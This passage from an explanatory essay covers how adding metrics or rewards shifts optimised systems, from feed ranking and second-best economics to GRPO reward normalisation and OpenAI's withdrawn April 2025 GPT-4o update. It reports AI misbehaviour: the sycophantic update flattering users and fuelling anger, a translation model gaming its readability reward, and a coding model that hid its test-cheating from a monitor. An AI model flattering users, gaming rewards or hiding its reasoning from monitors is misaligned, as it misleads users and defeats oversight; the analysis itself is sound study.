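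Employers and developers can also choose what to measure. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) considers a shop that wants its cashiers to be both quick and friendly. Better scanner data make speed easier to measure, which gives cashiers more reason to work quickly and less reason to be friendly. Under the paper's assumptions, the shop should then move resources from analysing scanner data to analysing customer feedback. By the same logic, a platform that already has vast amounts of click data would do better to spend its next measurement budget on asking users how they are than on predicting clicks slightly more accurately.

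## How adding a metric moves the best solution

A team that finds diversity and wellbeing at zero will probably want to add one of them to the objective. In the four-goal feed, the optimiser that maximised *A* + *B* finished with 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement quality, and a utility of 14.14. Suppose the team can measure diversity accurately and gives it the same weight as the other two. The three goals use attention in the same way, so the optimiser now divides the budget equally:

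*A* = *B* = *C* = 10/√3 = 5.77

Utility rises to 17.32, while wellbeing stays at zero. Revenue and engagement quality each fall by 18 per cent, although their weights haven't changed, because they now share the budget with a third goal.

A smaller weight gains more diversity relative to the revenue and engagement quality lost. At a weight of 0.1, diversity reaches 0.71 while revenue and engagement quality fall by less than 0.02 each. The losses are small because the optimiser had already maximised *A* + *B*, and small changes to the solution hardly affect the sum near its maximum.

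### A wellbeing metric that also counts arguments

Suppose the team goes back to optimising the feed for *A* + *B* and adds wellbeing instead. The team has to use a proxy, which rises when the feed shows posts that help people but also when it shows heated arguments. A proxy that counts comments could easily have this flaw, as Facebook found with its "meaningful social interactions" metric.

Let *X* be the amount of heated argument. Heated argument takes up attention, so we add *X*² to the sum of squares. Each unit of *X* also lowers wellbeing by one. *D* now stands for the wellbeing that helpful posts create, so overall wellbeing is *D* − *X*, which can be negative. Utility is then *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* − *X*.

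If the metric is *D* + 2*X* and its weight is *w*, the optimiser maximises *A* + *B* + *w*(*D* + 2*X*). Under this budget it gives each thing an amount proportional to its weight, so there is twice as much argument as help. Utility is:

*U* = 10(2 − *w*)/√(2 + 5*w*²)

A milder flaw, with the metric *D* + 0.5*X*, gives:

*U* = 10(2 + 0.5*w*)/√(2 + 1.25*w*²)

| Metric | Weight | Metric's reading | Wellbeing (*D* − *X*) | Utility |
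|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0 | 14.14 |
| *D* + 2*X* | 0.1 | 3.49 | −0.70 | 13.27 |
| *D* + 2*X* | 0.4 | 11.95 | −2.39 | 9.56 |
| *D* + 2*X* | 1 | 18.90 | −3.78 | 3.78 |
| *D* + 0.5*X* | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 14.45 |
| *D* + 0.5*X* | 0.4 | 3.37 | 1.35 | 14.83 |
| *D* + 0.5*X* | 1 | 6.93 | 2.77 | 13.87 |

With the badly flawed metric, the reading climbs to 18.90 while wellbeing and utility both fall. The milder metric gives the best result at a weight of 0.4. It helps at any weight up to about 0.89 and does harm beyond that.

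Wellbeing is twice as high at a weight of 1 as at 0.4, but a weight of 1 still does harm because revenue and engagement quality together fall by more than wellbeing rises. They lose 2.39 units and wellbeing gains 1.43, because part of the attention taken from them went to arguments. A team that looked only at wellbeing would miss this, even with a perfect measure of it. The best weight for the flawed metric adds only 0.69 to utility, whereas an accurate wellbeing metric with a weight of 1 would add 3.18.

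### When a small weight helps

It is possible to tell whether a small weight will help without solving the whole problem. The *gradient* of a score is a list of how much it rises for one more unit of each thing. In the order *A*, *B*, *C*, *D*, *X*, the gradients are:

- current objective: **o** = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- true utility: **u** = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1)
- metric *D* + 2*X*: **m** = (0, 0, 0, 1, 2)

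The optimiser divides attention in proportion to **o** + *w***m**. Any part of **m** that lies along **o** makes this list longer without changing its proportions, and the budget cancels the extra length. Only the remainder can move the feed:

**r** = **m** − [(**m**·**o**)/(**o**·**o**)] **o**

The dot in **u**·**r** means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For a very small weight, utility changes at a rate of (10/√2) × (**u**·**r**) per unit of weight. The metric therefore increases utility if **u**·**r** is positive, meaning that **u** and **r** point broadly the same way.

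Neither version of the wellbeing metric overlaps with the objective, so **r** equals **m**. For *D* + 2*X*, **u**·**r** is 1 − 2 = −1, and even a tiny weight lowers utility. For *D* + 0.5*X*, it is +0.5, and a small weight raises utility. At a weight of 0.1, the rule predicts a gain of 0.35, close to the actual 0.31. At a weight of 1, it predicts a gain of 3.54, but utility falls by 0.27.

The subtraction matters when a new metric overlaps with the old objective. For example, a satisfaction score equal to *A* + *B* + *X* is positively aligned with utility, since **u**·**m** = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and might well have risen and fallen with utility in past data. But the feed already maximises *A* + *B*, so the subtraction leaves only *X*, and adding the score with a weight of 0.1 lowers utility to 13.47.

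Economists use a related idea for performance pay. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) uses a multitask model to describe any performance measure by two parameters, its distortion and its risk. The gradient rule concerns only distortion, so a metric can satisfy it and still be too noisy to use.

### What the flaw costs to exploit

The rule takes this form because every goal enters the attention budget as a square with the same coefficient. If some goals use up attention faster than others, each entry must be divided by its goal's coefficient before adding. If heated argument takes four times as much attention, 4*X*² enters the budget. The sum for *D* + 2*X* becomes 1 − 2/4 = +0.5, and a small weight on the badly flawed metric now helps. If argument takes only a quarter as much attention, the sum for *D* + 0.5*X* becomes 1 − 0.5/0.25 = −1, and even a small weight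 on the milder metric does harm. A team therefore needs to know both how closely a metric tracks wellbeing and how much attention the system uses to raise it in the wrong way, and angry replies probably take less attention to produce than good advice.

Because costs are squared, the first small amount of anything also uses almost none of the budget. If each unit of argument used 5 extra units of the budget, the optimiser would produce no arguments until the weight on *D* + 2*X* reached about 0.18. Up to that point, the metric would work as if it had no flaw, and utility would rise to 15.28. Beyond it, arguments would appear and utility would fall, which a trial at a low weight would not reveal.

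When goals interfere with each other, the losses are also uneven. In the earlier example with the accurate diversity metric, varied posts might make adverts harder to target, which would add *A* × *C* to the cost. Giving diversity a weight of 1 would then cut revenue by 38 per cent and engagement quality by only 7 per cent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sensitivity takes costs into account, so it would reflect this interference, but only if the company knew about it.

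These calculations assume that the optimiser is equally capable whatever weights its goals are given. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) questions this for machine learning, using the example of a system that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia. In training, the system learns to tell the X-rays apart and to choose what to report based on what it has learned. A heavier penalty for missed cases improves the choice but can weaken the incentive to learn to tell the X-rays apart, and the system may then do worse on the outcome the penalty was meant to protect.

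Suppose a model is trained to detect pneumonia from X-rays, half the patients have it, and the penalties for a missed case and a false alarm add up to 2. If both penalties are 1, a model that ignores the X-rays loses 0.5 per patient on average, so it can gain up to 0.5 by learning to read them. If the penalty is 1.98 for a missed case and 0.02 for a false alarm, the model can flag everybody and lose only 0.01, which leaves almost nothing to gain from reading the X-rays. An engineer might do better to train with equal penalties and apply the unequal ones afterwards, when turning the model's output into advice.

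### How far the feed moves

Adding a metric may hardly change the feed. Cunningham (2023), in *Thinking About Tradeoffs?*, distinguishes "tight" trade-offs, where the weights barely matter, from "loose" ones, where they matter a lot. Whether a trade-off is tight or loose depends on how strongly the two metrics are correlated across the available posts.

For a ranking formula, Cunningham derived the result exactly, on the assumption that the predictions are well calibrated and follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions). If both have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, and the second has a weight of *w* relative to the first, the feed delivers:

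- first outcome: (1 + *w*ρ)/√(1 + *w*² + 2*w*ρ)
- second outcome: (*w* + ρ)/√(1 + *w*² + 2*w*ρ)

Zero is the average over all posts, and 1 is the most that ranking can achieve for that outcome. Raising *w* from 0 to 1 has these effects:

| Correlation | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 0.90 → 0.97 |
| 0 | 1.00 → 0.71 | 0 → 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 → 0.50 | −0.50 → 0.50 |

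With a correlation of 0.9, the company would show much the same posts either way. In Cunningham's simulations, the frontier kept a roughly similar shape under several other distributions, so the formula is a reasonable first guess when the predictions are not normally distributed.

The same algebra applies to a goal that neither metric includes. If wellbeing has a correlation of *r*₁ with the first prediction and *r*₂ with the second, a small weight on the second helps wellbeing only if *r*₂ is greater than ρ × *r*₁. This is the gradient rule with the overlap subtracted. For example, if *r*₁ = 0.2, *r*₂ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, adding the second metric lowers wellbeing even though the two are positively correlated, because 0.1 is less than 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A company could estimate ρ from its logs in an afternoon, but estimating *r*₁ and *r*₂ would require a measure of wellbeing for individual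 posts, which nobody has.

Cunningham also expects trade-offs to be looser higher up in a company. A ranking formula can only reorder posts that already exist, while a new company goal can move staff from one product to another. The argument about staff is geometric, and Cunningham notes that it still lacks a formal derivation. If it is right, a wellbeing metric that makes little difference in the ranking formula could change much more as a company goal, including things nobody had connected with wellbeing.

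### Sudden jumps

When a system has to choose between separate options, its behaviour can change all at once. Here the objective is engagement plus *w* times a new metric, and diversity is left out:

| Feed | Engagement | New metric | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10.00 | 2 | 8 |
| Q | 9.99 | 3 | 1 |

P is the best solution for any weight below 0.01, and Q is the best for any weight above it. At a weight of 0.02, Q scores 10.05 and P scores 10.04. Switching from P to Q lowers engagement by 0.1% and raises the new metric by one point, but it also cuts diversity from 8 to 1. A team that raised the weight from 0.002 to 0.008 would have seen no change and might have concluded that the metric was harmless.

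*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) illustrates this with a reward that depends on a single number, *c*. An agent moves left or right and earns *c* times its position, so it should go right if *c* is positive and left if *c* is negative. A small change in *c* doesn't affect the best direction unless *c* is close enough to zero for the change to flip its sign.

A smooth frontier that is almost straight can behave in nearly the same way. On the curve *E* = 10 − *W* − 0.01*W*², a company that gives engagement and wellbeing a weight of 1 each chooses 10 units of engagement and none of wellbeing. Raising the weight on wellbeing to 1.1 moves it to 4.75 units of engagement and 5 of wellbeing.

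Near-ties are common in language models. If trainers reward only a correct final answer, every line of reasoning that reaches it earns the same score. Xu (2025) proved in *The Policy Cliff* that when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only best action. The same holds when the reward combines several signals. If the best action stays unique under small changes to the reward, the best policy changes continuously with the reward.

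Designers can use such ties to their advantage. Xu discusses a model whose trainers gave it 1 point for a correct answer and took off 0.0003 points for each token (a word or part of a word) by which its reasoning missed a requested length. The penalty was larger than it looks, since the model lost 0.3 points if it missed by 1,000 tokens. The model learned to keep to the length and still did better on mathematics than a comparison model with a hard limit. In another case, trainers penalised a coding model whenever a monitor caught it planning to cheat on tests. The model passed more tests honestly, but when it still cheated, its reasoning looked innocent and the monitor almost never caught it. Xu accepts that nobody knows whether that penalty was a small change to the reward.

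Xu ran a more direct experiment, training a large model with separate rewards for safety, human values and general quality, then training another after slightly modifying the safety reward. Scores shifted considerably across a range of safety and human-value tests. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference. These results are suggestive, but they come from comparing individual models, so some of the difference could be the ordinary variation between training runs that Xu mentions elsewhere.

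*Entropy regularisation* can soften the jumps by rewarding a system for spreading its choices over options with similar scores. With a moderate setting (a "temperature" of 0.1), the system would choose Q 47.5 per cent of the time when the new metric has a weight of 0 and 52.5 per cent when it has a weight of 0.02. The drawback is that the system shows the slightly worse feed nearly half the time. In this example, average diversity is already down to about 4.7 at a weight of 0.

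Large systems also smooth out some of the change, because different users' feeds switch at different weights and the overall result shifts gradually. This smoothing helps less when a metric breaks most ties in the same direction. For example, a small bonus for agreeable answers could make a chatbot flatter users in thousands of unrelated conversations.

Jumps can occur even when the objective stays the same. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) kept a flawed proxy fixed and increased the size of the models trained on it. The proxy reward rose and the true reward fell, in some cases suddenly, as the models switched to a different kind of behaviour. A weight that was safe for one model may therefore not be safe for the next one.

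### The theory of the second best

Correcting a mistake can make a system worse if another mistake was offsetting it. Suppose a feed's comment metric mistakenly gives heated argument a weight of +2, while a toxicity penalty gives it −2, twice the harm it does. The two cancel, so the feed contains no arguments and utility is 14.14. A manager notices that the penalty is too harsh and corrects it to −1. Argument now has a net weight of +1, so the optimiser gives it as much attention as revenue, and utility falls to 5.77.

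Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster stated the general version of this warning for economics in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An ideal economy has to meet many conditions. If one of them cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy, even when that is possible.

Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, worked through a case with three goods, here called food, wine and beer. Food is untaxed, wine has a fixed tax, and the government can change the tax on beer. If wine is untaxed, the best tax on beer is zero. If wine is taxed at 10 per cent, the best tax on beer is about 4.6 per cent, and abolishing an existing beer tax of up to 9.6 per cent makes people worse off. If wine is taxed at 100 per cent, abolishing a beer tax of up to 61 per cent makes people worse off. Taxing wine alone pushes people from wine to beer, and a tax on beer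 reverses some of that shift.

The best correction depends on how the goods are related. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls the original example of a country that taxes imports. If beer complements food, the best tax on beer is higher than the tax on wine, but if beer complements wine, the government should subsidise beer. For a feed, this means the right weight for an accurate metric can depend on faults elsewhere in the objective.

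Davis and Whinston objected in 1965 that parts of an economy that do not affect each other can be corrected separately. Their objection partly holds for the four-goal feed. The best weight on diversity is 1, its true value, whether or not the objective includes wellbeing, because the goals interact only through the shared budget. But if each unit of diversity also lowered wellbeing by half a unit, and the objective still left out wellbeing, the best weight would be 0.5. Lipsey accepts the objection in principle but knows of few, if any, real cases where parts of an economy are separate in this way.

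Other critics ask why a government would not just remove the original fault. The manager could have corrected the comment metric and the penalty together, and utility would have stayed at 14.14. Lipsey replies that real economies have too many faults to remove them all, and that removing only some brings the problem back. The same is probably true of a formula with sixty predictions.

Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that people who don't know which way to adjust should follow the ideal rule anyway. If damage grows faster the further one moves from the best setting, a change made without knowing the right direction loses more on average than it gains. Lipsey answers that this is an argument for keeping the current setting, whatever it is. He also denies that damage can keep accelerating, since no tax on peanuts, however high, could reduce a society's welfare to zero. His reply is convincing against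 the general rule, but Ng's assumption seems reasonable for small changes near the best setting.

*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, in the Cato Journal, criticises second-best theory more harshly, arguing that it suits blackboard demonstrations but cannot help with real policy. The theory certainly doesn't determine which weight a company should choose. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, a philosophy paper, takes the opposite view and applies the theory to the choice of abstract principles as well as policies.

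Bhagwati and colleagues argued in 1969 that, as a general rule, a small dose of a corrective policy is better than none, because its benefit is at first large compared with the new distortion it causes. The small weight on diversity worked for this reason. Lipsey points out that the rule holds only if the policy disturbs something that was previously undistorted, and he doubts that any real market meets this condition. For example, if a feed's ranking already puts too little emphasis on engagement quality, a new metric that reduces that emphasis even slightly could make the feed a good deal worse.

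Lipsey advises making improvements case by case, with narrower aims than the welfare of everyone, and watching for side effects in parts of the system that seem unrelated. Economists can often say which of two farm programmes is better without knowing the ideal economy. A platform can likewise compare two feeds without knowing the ideal weights, as long as it measures more than the metric it has just added.

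## Why a stated weight differs from a metric's real influence

A company can know every weight in its objective without knowing how much each metric influences the result. Influence also depends on how much a metric's values vary and on whether they rise and fall with the other metrics. If every candidate post has the same quality score, the score adds the same amount to each post's total and cannot affect the ranking, however large its weight.

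X's formula gives a report a weight of −234, which is 468 times the size of a like's weight of 0.5. Suppose that, across the posts a user might see, the predicted chance of a like has a standard deviation (SD) of 4 percentage points and the predicted chance of a report has an SD of 0.01 percentage points. After weighting, the like term has an SD of 0.02 and the report term an SD of about 0.023, so the two have nearly the same influence on the order of posts.

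### A formula for effective weight

A metric's *effective weight* is its influence on what the system does. One simple measure is the correlation between the metric and the total score. If the correlation is 1, the total ranks options exactly as the metric does. If it is 0, options with high totals are on average no better on that metric than options with low totals, and if it is negative, they are on average worse.

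Suppose an objective contains one old metric and the company adds a new one. Let σo and σn be the SDs of the two terms after weighting, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The total then has an SD of √(σo² + σn² + 2ρσoσn), and its covariance with the old term is σo² + ρσoσn. Dividing the covariance by both SDs gives:

effective weight of the old metric = (σo + ρσn) / √(σo² + σn² + 2ρσoσn)

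Before the addition, σn is zero and the old metric has an effective weight of 1. The table gives its effective weight afterwards, with σo set to 1.

| Spread of new metric (σn) | Correlation (ρ) | Old metric's effective weight | New metric's effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.87 |

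The old metric has the same stated weight in every row, but in the last row it has no influence. If the correlation were −0.8, its effective weight would be −0.45, so the system would tend to choose options that do badly on it.

This is the same formula Cunningham derived for ranking two predictions, with *w* as the ratio of the spreads. If the scores follow a bell curve, a metric's effective weight is therefore also the share of the greatest possible gain on that metric that the ranking achieves. A metric left out of the objective can also have an effective weight if it correlates with something included.

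Compilers of league tables have the same problem. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined six composite indices, including the Human Development Index and two popular university rankings. They measured each component's importance with a version of correlation that allows for curved relationships. The stated weights hardly ever matched the measured importance. Often the components were so correlated with each other that no set of positive weights could have given them the importance the compilers had declared.

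Dividing every metric by its SD and weighting them equally does not solve this, because a metric that correlates with the others still counts for more (*Purely analytic composites*, 2026). Suppose a feed adds up standardised scores for likes, comments and a wellbeing survey. Likes and comments correlate at 0.8, and neither correlates with the survey. Likes and comments then each have an effective weight of 0.84, while the wellbeing survey has 0.47.

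### Training with a fixed amount of influence

Spread matters even more in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each is scored. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which determines how far training raises or lowers the chance of similar answers. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are about +1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. Scores of 20, 10, 10 and 0 would give the same advantages.

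Trainers usually add several rewards together and then normalise the total. Unless every answer has the same total, the resulting advantages have a standard deviation of 1, so a new reward takes some of the influence of the old ones without increasing the overall strength of the training. The formula for effective weight still applies, because the advantage is only a rescaled total.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved the general formula for any number of rewards in *MO-GRPO*, assuming large groups. They simulated two independent rewards with SDs of 1 and 5, for which the formula gives effective weights of 0.20 and 0.98. The effect of a correlation between rewards also depends on their scale. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), GRPO's normalisation responds more to a weak correlation involving a large-scale reward than to a strong one between two smaller-scale rewards.

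Ichihara and colleagues then trained three small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. One model, a version of Meta's Llama, rose from 0.67 to 0.90 on readability but fell from 0.65 to 0.60 on accuracy. In one example, it produced a simplified English sentence instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge preferred its translations to the original model's only 35.6 per cent of the time.

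To remedy this, the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them, which gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence. The judge then preferred the trained Llama model 68.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary GRPO did less harm to the other two models. After that training, the judge preferred their translations to the originals 66 and 53 per cent of the time, and both models scored higher with separate normalisation.

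### Different outcomes with the same training signal

Normalising the total also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, illustrates this with two answers to a prompt and two yes/no rewards, for example one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Each answer's total is therefore 0, 1 or 2. The paper's alternative, also called GDPO, normalises each reward within the group, adds the results using the stated weights, and then normalises again across the whole batch of prompts. The table shows the advantages before that last step.

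| Totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

When one of two answers in a group earns no reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO distinguishes these cases, but it can't distinguish every case. Liu and colleagues describe a group in which two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, and they write that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages. With equal weights, however, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, so all three advantages are zero.

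The researchers tested both methods by training small models to use external software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 30.2 per cent accuracy with GRPO and 32.8 per cent with GDPO. It used the right format 76.3 per cent of the time with GRPO and 80.7 per cent with GDPO. GRPO without the division by the SD did worse than either, with 29.3 per cent accuracy and no correctly formatted answers. This may be partly because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

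Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, in effect divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation on each prompt. If 8 of 16 answers have the wrong format, each of them gets an advantage of about −0.97 on the format reward. If only one does, it gets −3.75. This is useful when a rare failure is serious, but it would also amplify small differences in a noisy satisfaction score.

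### When the easy reward wins whatever its weight

In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues gave models one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. Writing less is much easier than solving competition problems. In one model's training, the length score was almost perfect within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness fell at first.

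An engineer who cares more about correctness than length would naturally lower the weight on length. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a *conditional reward*, which rewards a short response only if the answer is correct. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, followed by the percentage of responses over the length limit. Before training, these were 55.4% and 85.6%.

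| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

With the ordinary reward, halving the weight on length hardly changed the share of long responses. Even at a quarter of the original weight, fewer than 5 per cent of responses were over the limit. Accuracy recovered somewhat as the weight fell, but it stayed below its level before training in all eight cases.

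GRPO's arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a model writes four wrong answers to a hard problem, two short and two long. If the length reward has a weight of 1, their total rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. If it has a weight of 0.25, they are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its SD gives the short answers an advantage of +0.87 and the long ones −0.87 at either weight. Whenever the hard reward is the same for every answer in a group, the easy one determines the whole signal. GDPO is less prone to this because its last normalisation covers many prompts, but the length reward still dominated under GDPO.

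The conditional reward removes that signal, because wrong answers earn nothing for being short. Each lower weight on length then produced more long responses, roughly as an engineer would expect. With GDPO, accuracy also ended above its starting level at all four weights. The tradeoff was some loss of brevity, with about a third of responses over the limit at the three lower weights. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of a point or two may be chance, but accuracy averaged over five sets of problems was also higher with the conditional reward in almost every setting.

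A chatbot developer could use the same design and reward an answer for pleasing the user only if it is also accurate. This resembles the version of strict priority in which one goal comes first up to a threshold. The design requires a dependable test of the more important goal, and such tests exist for mathematics but not for wellbeing. A model that rarely passes the test also learns little about the second goal.

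Giving the easy reward a very small weight is not always safe. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which no answer can earn both the primary reward and an auxiliary one. Under some conditions, training with GRPO favoured the primary reward as long as the auxiliary weight stayed below a threshold, such as 0.59 or 0.88 of the primary weight. Under others, no auxiliary weight was low enough to make training favour the primary reward.

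### Other ways to correct the influence

Later methods change the weights during training or combine the rewards at a later stage. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the influence of any reward that is already close to its maximum. They normalise each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then use:

adjusted weight = stated weight × (1 − *s*)^γ

Here *s* is the reward's current average on a scale from its minimum to its maximum, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. If γ is 1, the format reward averages 0.95 and the correctness reward averages 0.40, then format keeps 5 per cent of its weight and correctness keeps 60 per cent. The weight of correctness relative to format therefore rises twelvefold. In mathematics tests, accuracy was higher than with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5 per cent on the AIME, though each setting had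 only one training run.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not prevent a goal that has been reached from slipping back. They also note that a reward's distance from its maximum may not show how much it can still improve. A survey-based reward that could never average more than 0.6 would keep at least 40 per cent of its weight however well the model did. A safety reward with an average of 0.99 would keep only 1 per cent, even if the few remaining failures were the most dangerous.

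*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewards separate for longer. It computes a gradient for each reward, which is the direction of change in the model that would raise that reward fastest. If two gradients broadly agree, ORPG partly evens out their sizes so that the larger one does not dominate. If they conflict, it either removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, or leaves the more important gradient intact and adjusts only the other.

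In tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, ORPG averaged 5.59 and 6.90, against 5.17 and 6.44 for GDPO. Most of the gain from the two rules came from evening out gradients that already agreed. In mathematics, ORPG was 66.7 per cent accurate, about a point better than the model before training, with responses 19 per cent shorter. GRPO, GDPO and a third method produced even shorter responses but were only 59 to 61 per cent accurate. Some of ORPG's advantage may come from comparing lengths only among correct answers, which is close to a conditional reward and makes the comparison a little uneven.

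Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove the effect of correlation between rewards by splitting them into uncorrelated components and applying the stated weights to those components. With three rewards, the average training reward was 3.8 per cent higher than with GDPO, but accuracy on new questions was slightly lower. The method can also penalise a reward that has a positive weight. If two rewards have weights *a* and *b*, with *a* the larger, this happens to the second reward when their correlation exceeds 2*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. In a mathematics test where the two rewards were almost identical, training reduced the format reward, which had the smaller weight, from 0.67 to 0.13.

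The researchers also raise the more basic question of what a stated weight means. If a weight of 0.3 on brevity means that each point of the raw brevity reward is worth 0.3, there is no need to correct for correlation. Correlation distorts the weight only if the developer meant brevity to have 30% of the influence after accounting for its overlap with accuracy. No normalisation method can determine which meaning the developer intended.

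### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew may be an example of a new signal weakening an old one. OpenAI released the update, a new version of ChatGPT's then main model, GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

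OpenAI usually tested many small changes to training separately, then combined them in one model. This update combined the new reward based on thumbs ratings with more recent data and changes to memory. OpenAI reported that each had looked beneficial alone, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably added to the problem, since users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

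A weighted sum can behave this way. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary reward and gains 0.4 points from each of three new signals. With one new signal, the flattering answer scores 0.6 points below an honest one, and with two it scores 0.2 below. With all three it scores 0.2 above, so training starts to favour flattery, even though testing the signals singly or in pairs would not have revealed the problem. If the new signals are independent and each has half the spread of the primary reward, the primary reward's effective weight falls from 1 to 0.89 with one new signal and to 0.76 with all three.

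This is only a possible mechanism, because OpenAI did not publish how it combined or normalised its rewards, or what its primary signal was. OpenAI did not describe its changes to memory and data as rewards, so if they contributed, they probably did so in another way. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### How the update passed its review

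Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and a small group of users tried it in an A/B test, a randomised comparison with the old version. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, hundreds of signals are checked before such a release.

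None of the tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked its testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI trusted the good test results over its testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

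The Decoder, a technology news site, gives a less forgiving account. It reports that a version labelled "HH" internally won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it to prioritise engagement. If that is right, the company had a specific warning and not just a vague unease.

OpenAI had some reason to be cautious about acting on vague unease. Interconnects notes that models often seem odd during development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them. A company that held back every model its testers disliked might release very few. But OpenAI has published no figures on how often such doubts prove correct, so outsiders cannot judge how much weight they deserved.

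By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) traces the first signs to March, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them extraordinarily well. The April update can't have caused those conversations, but it probably made an existing tendency much worse, which fits OpenAI's description of a primary signal that had been holding sycophancy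 in check.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, change its training to discourage sycophancy, and let users choose between several default personalities.

OpenAI's later, fuller statement was mostly about the review. The company committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight in the decision, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, and the first would probably have stopped this release if the company had applied it. Neither statement promised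 to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. The company also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But according to The Decoder, HH had done well on return visits. People may come back to a chatbot because it helps them or because it flatters them, so a longer-term metric does not remove the problem by itself.

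### Rewards based on users' reactions

Meta has published a more detailed experiment with a reward of this kind. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a response from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the weight on predicted Love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a trial with at least a million prompts per version, the results were:

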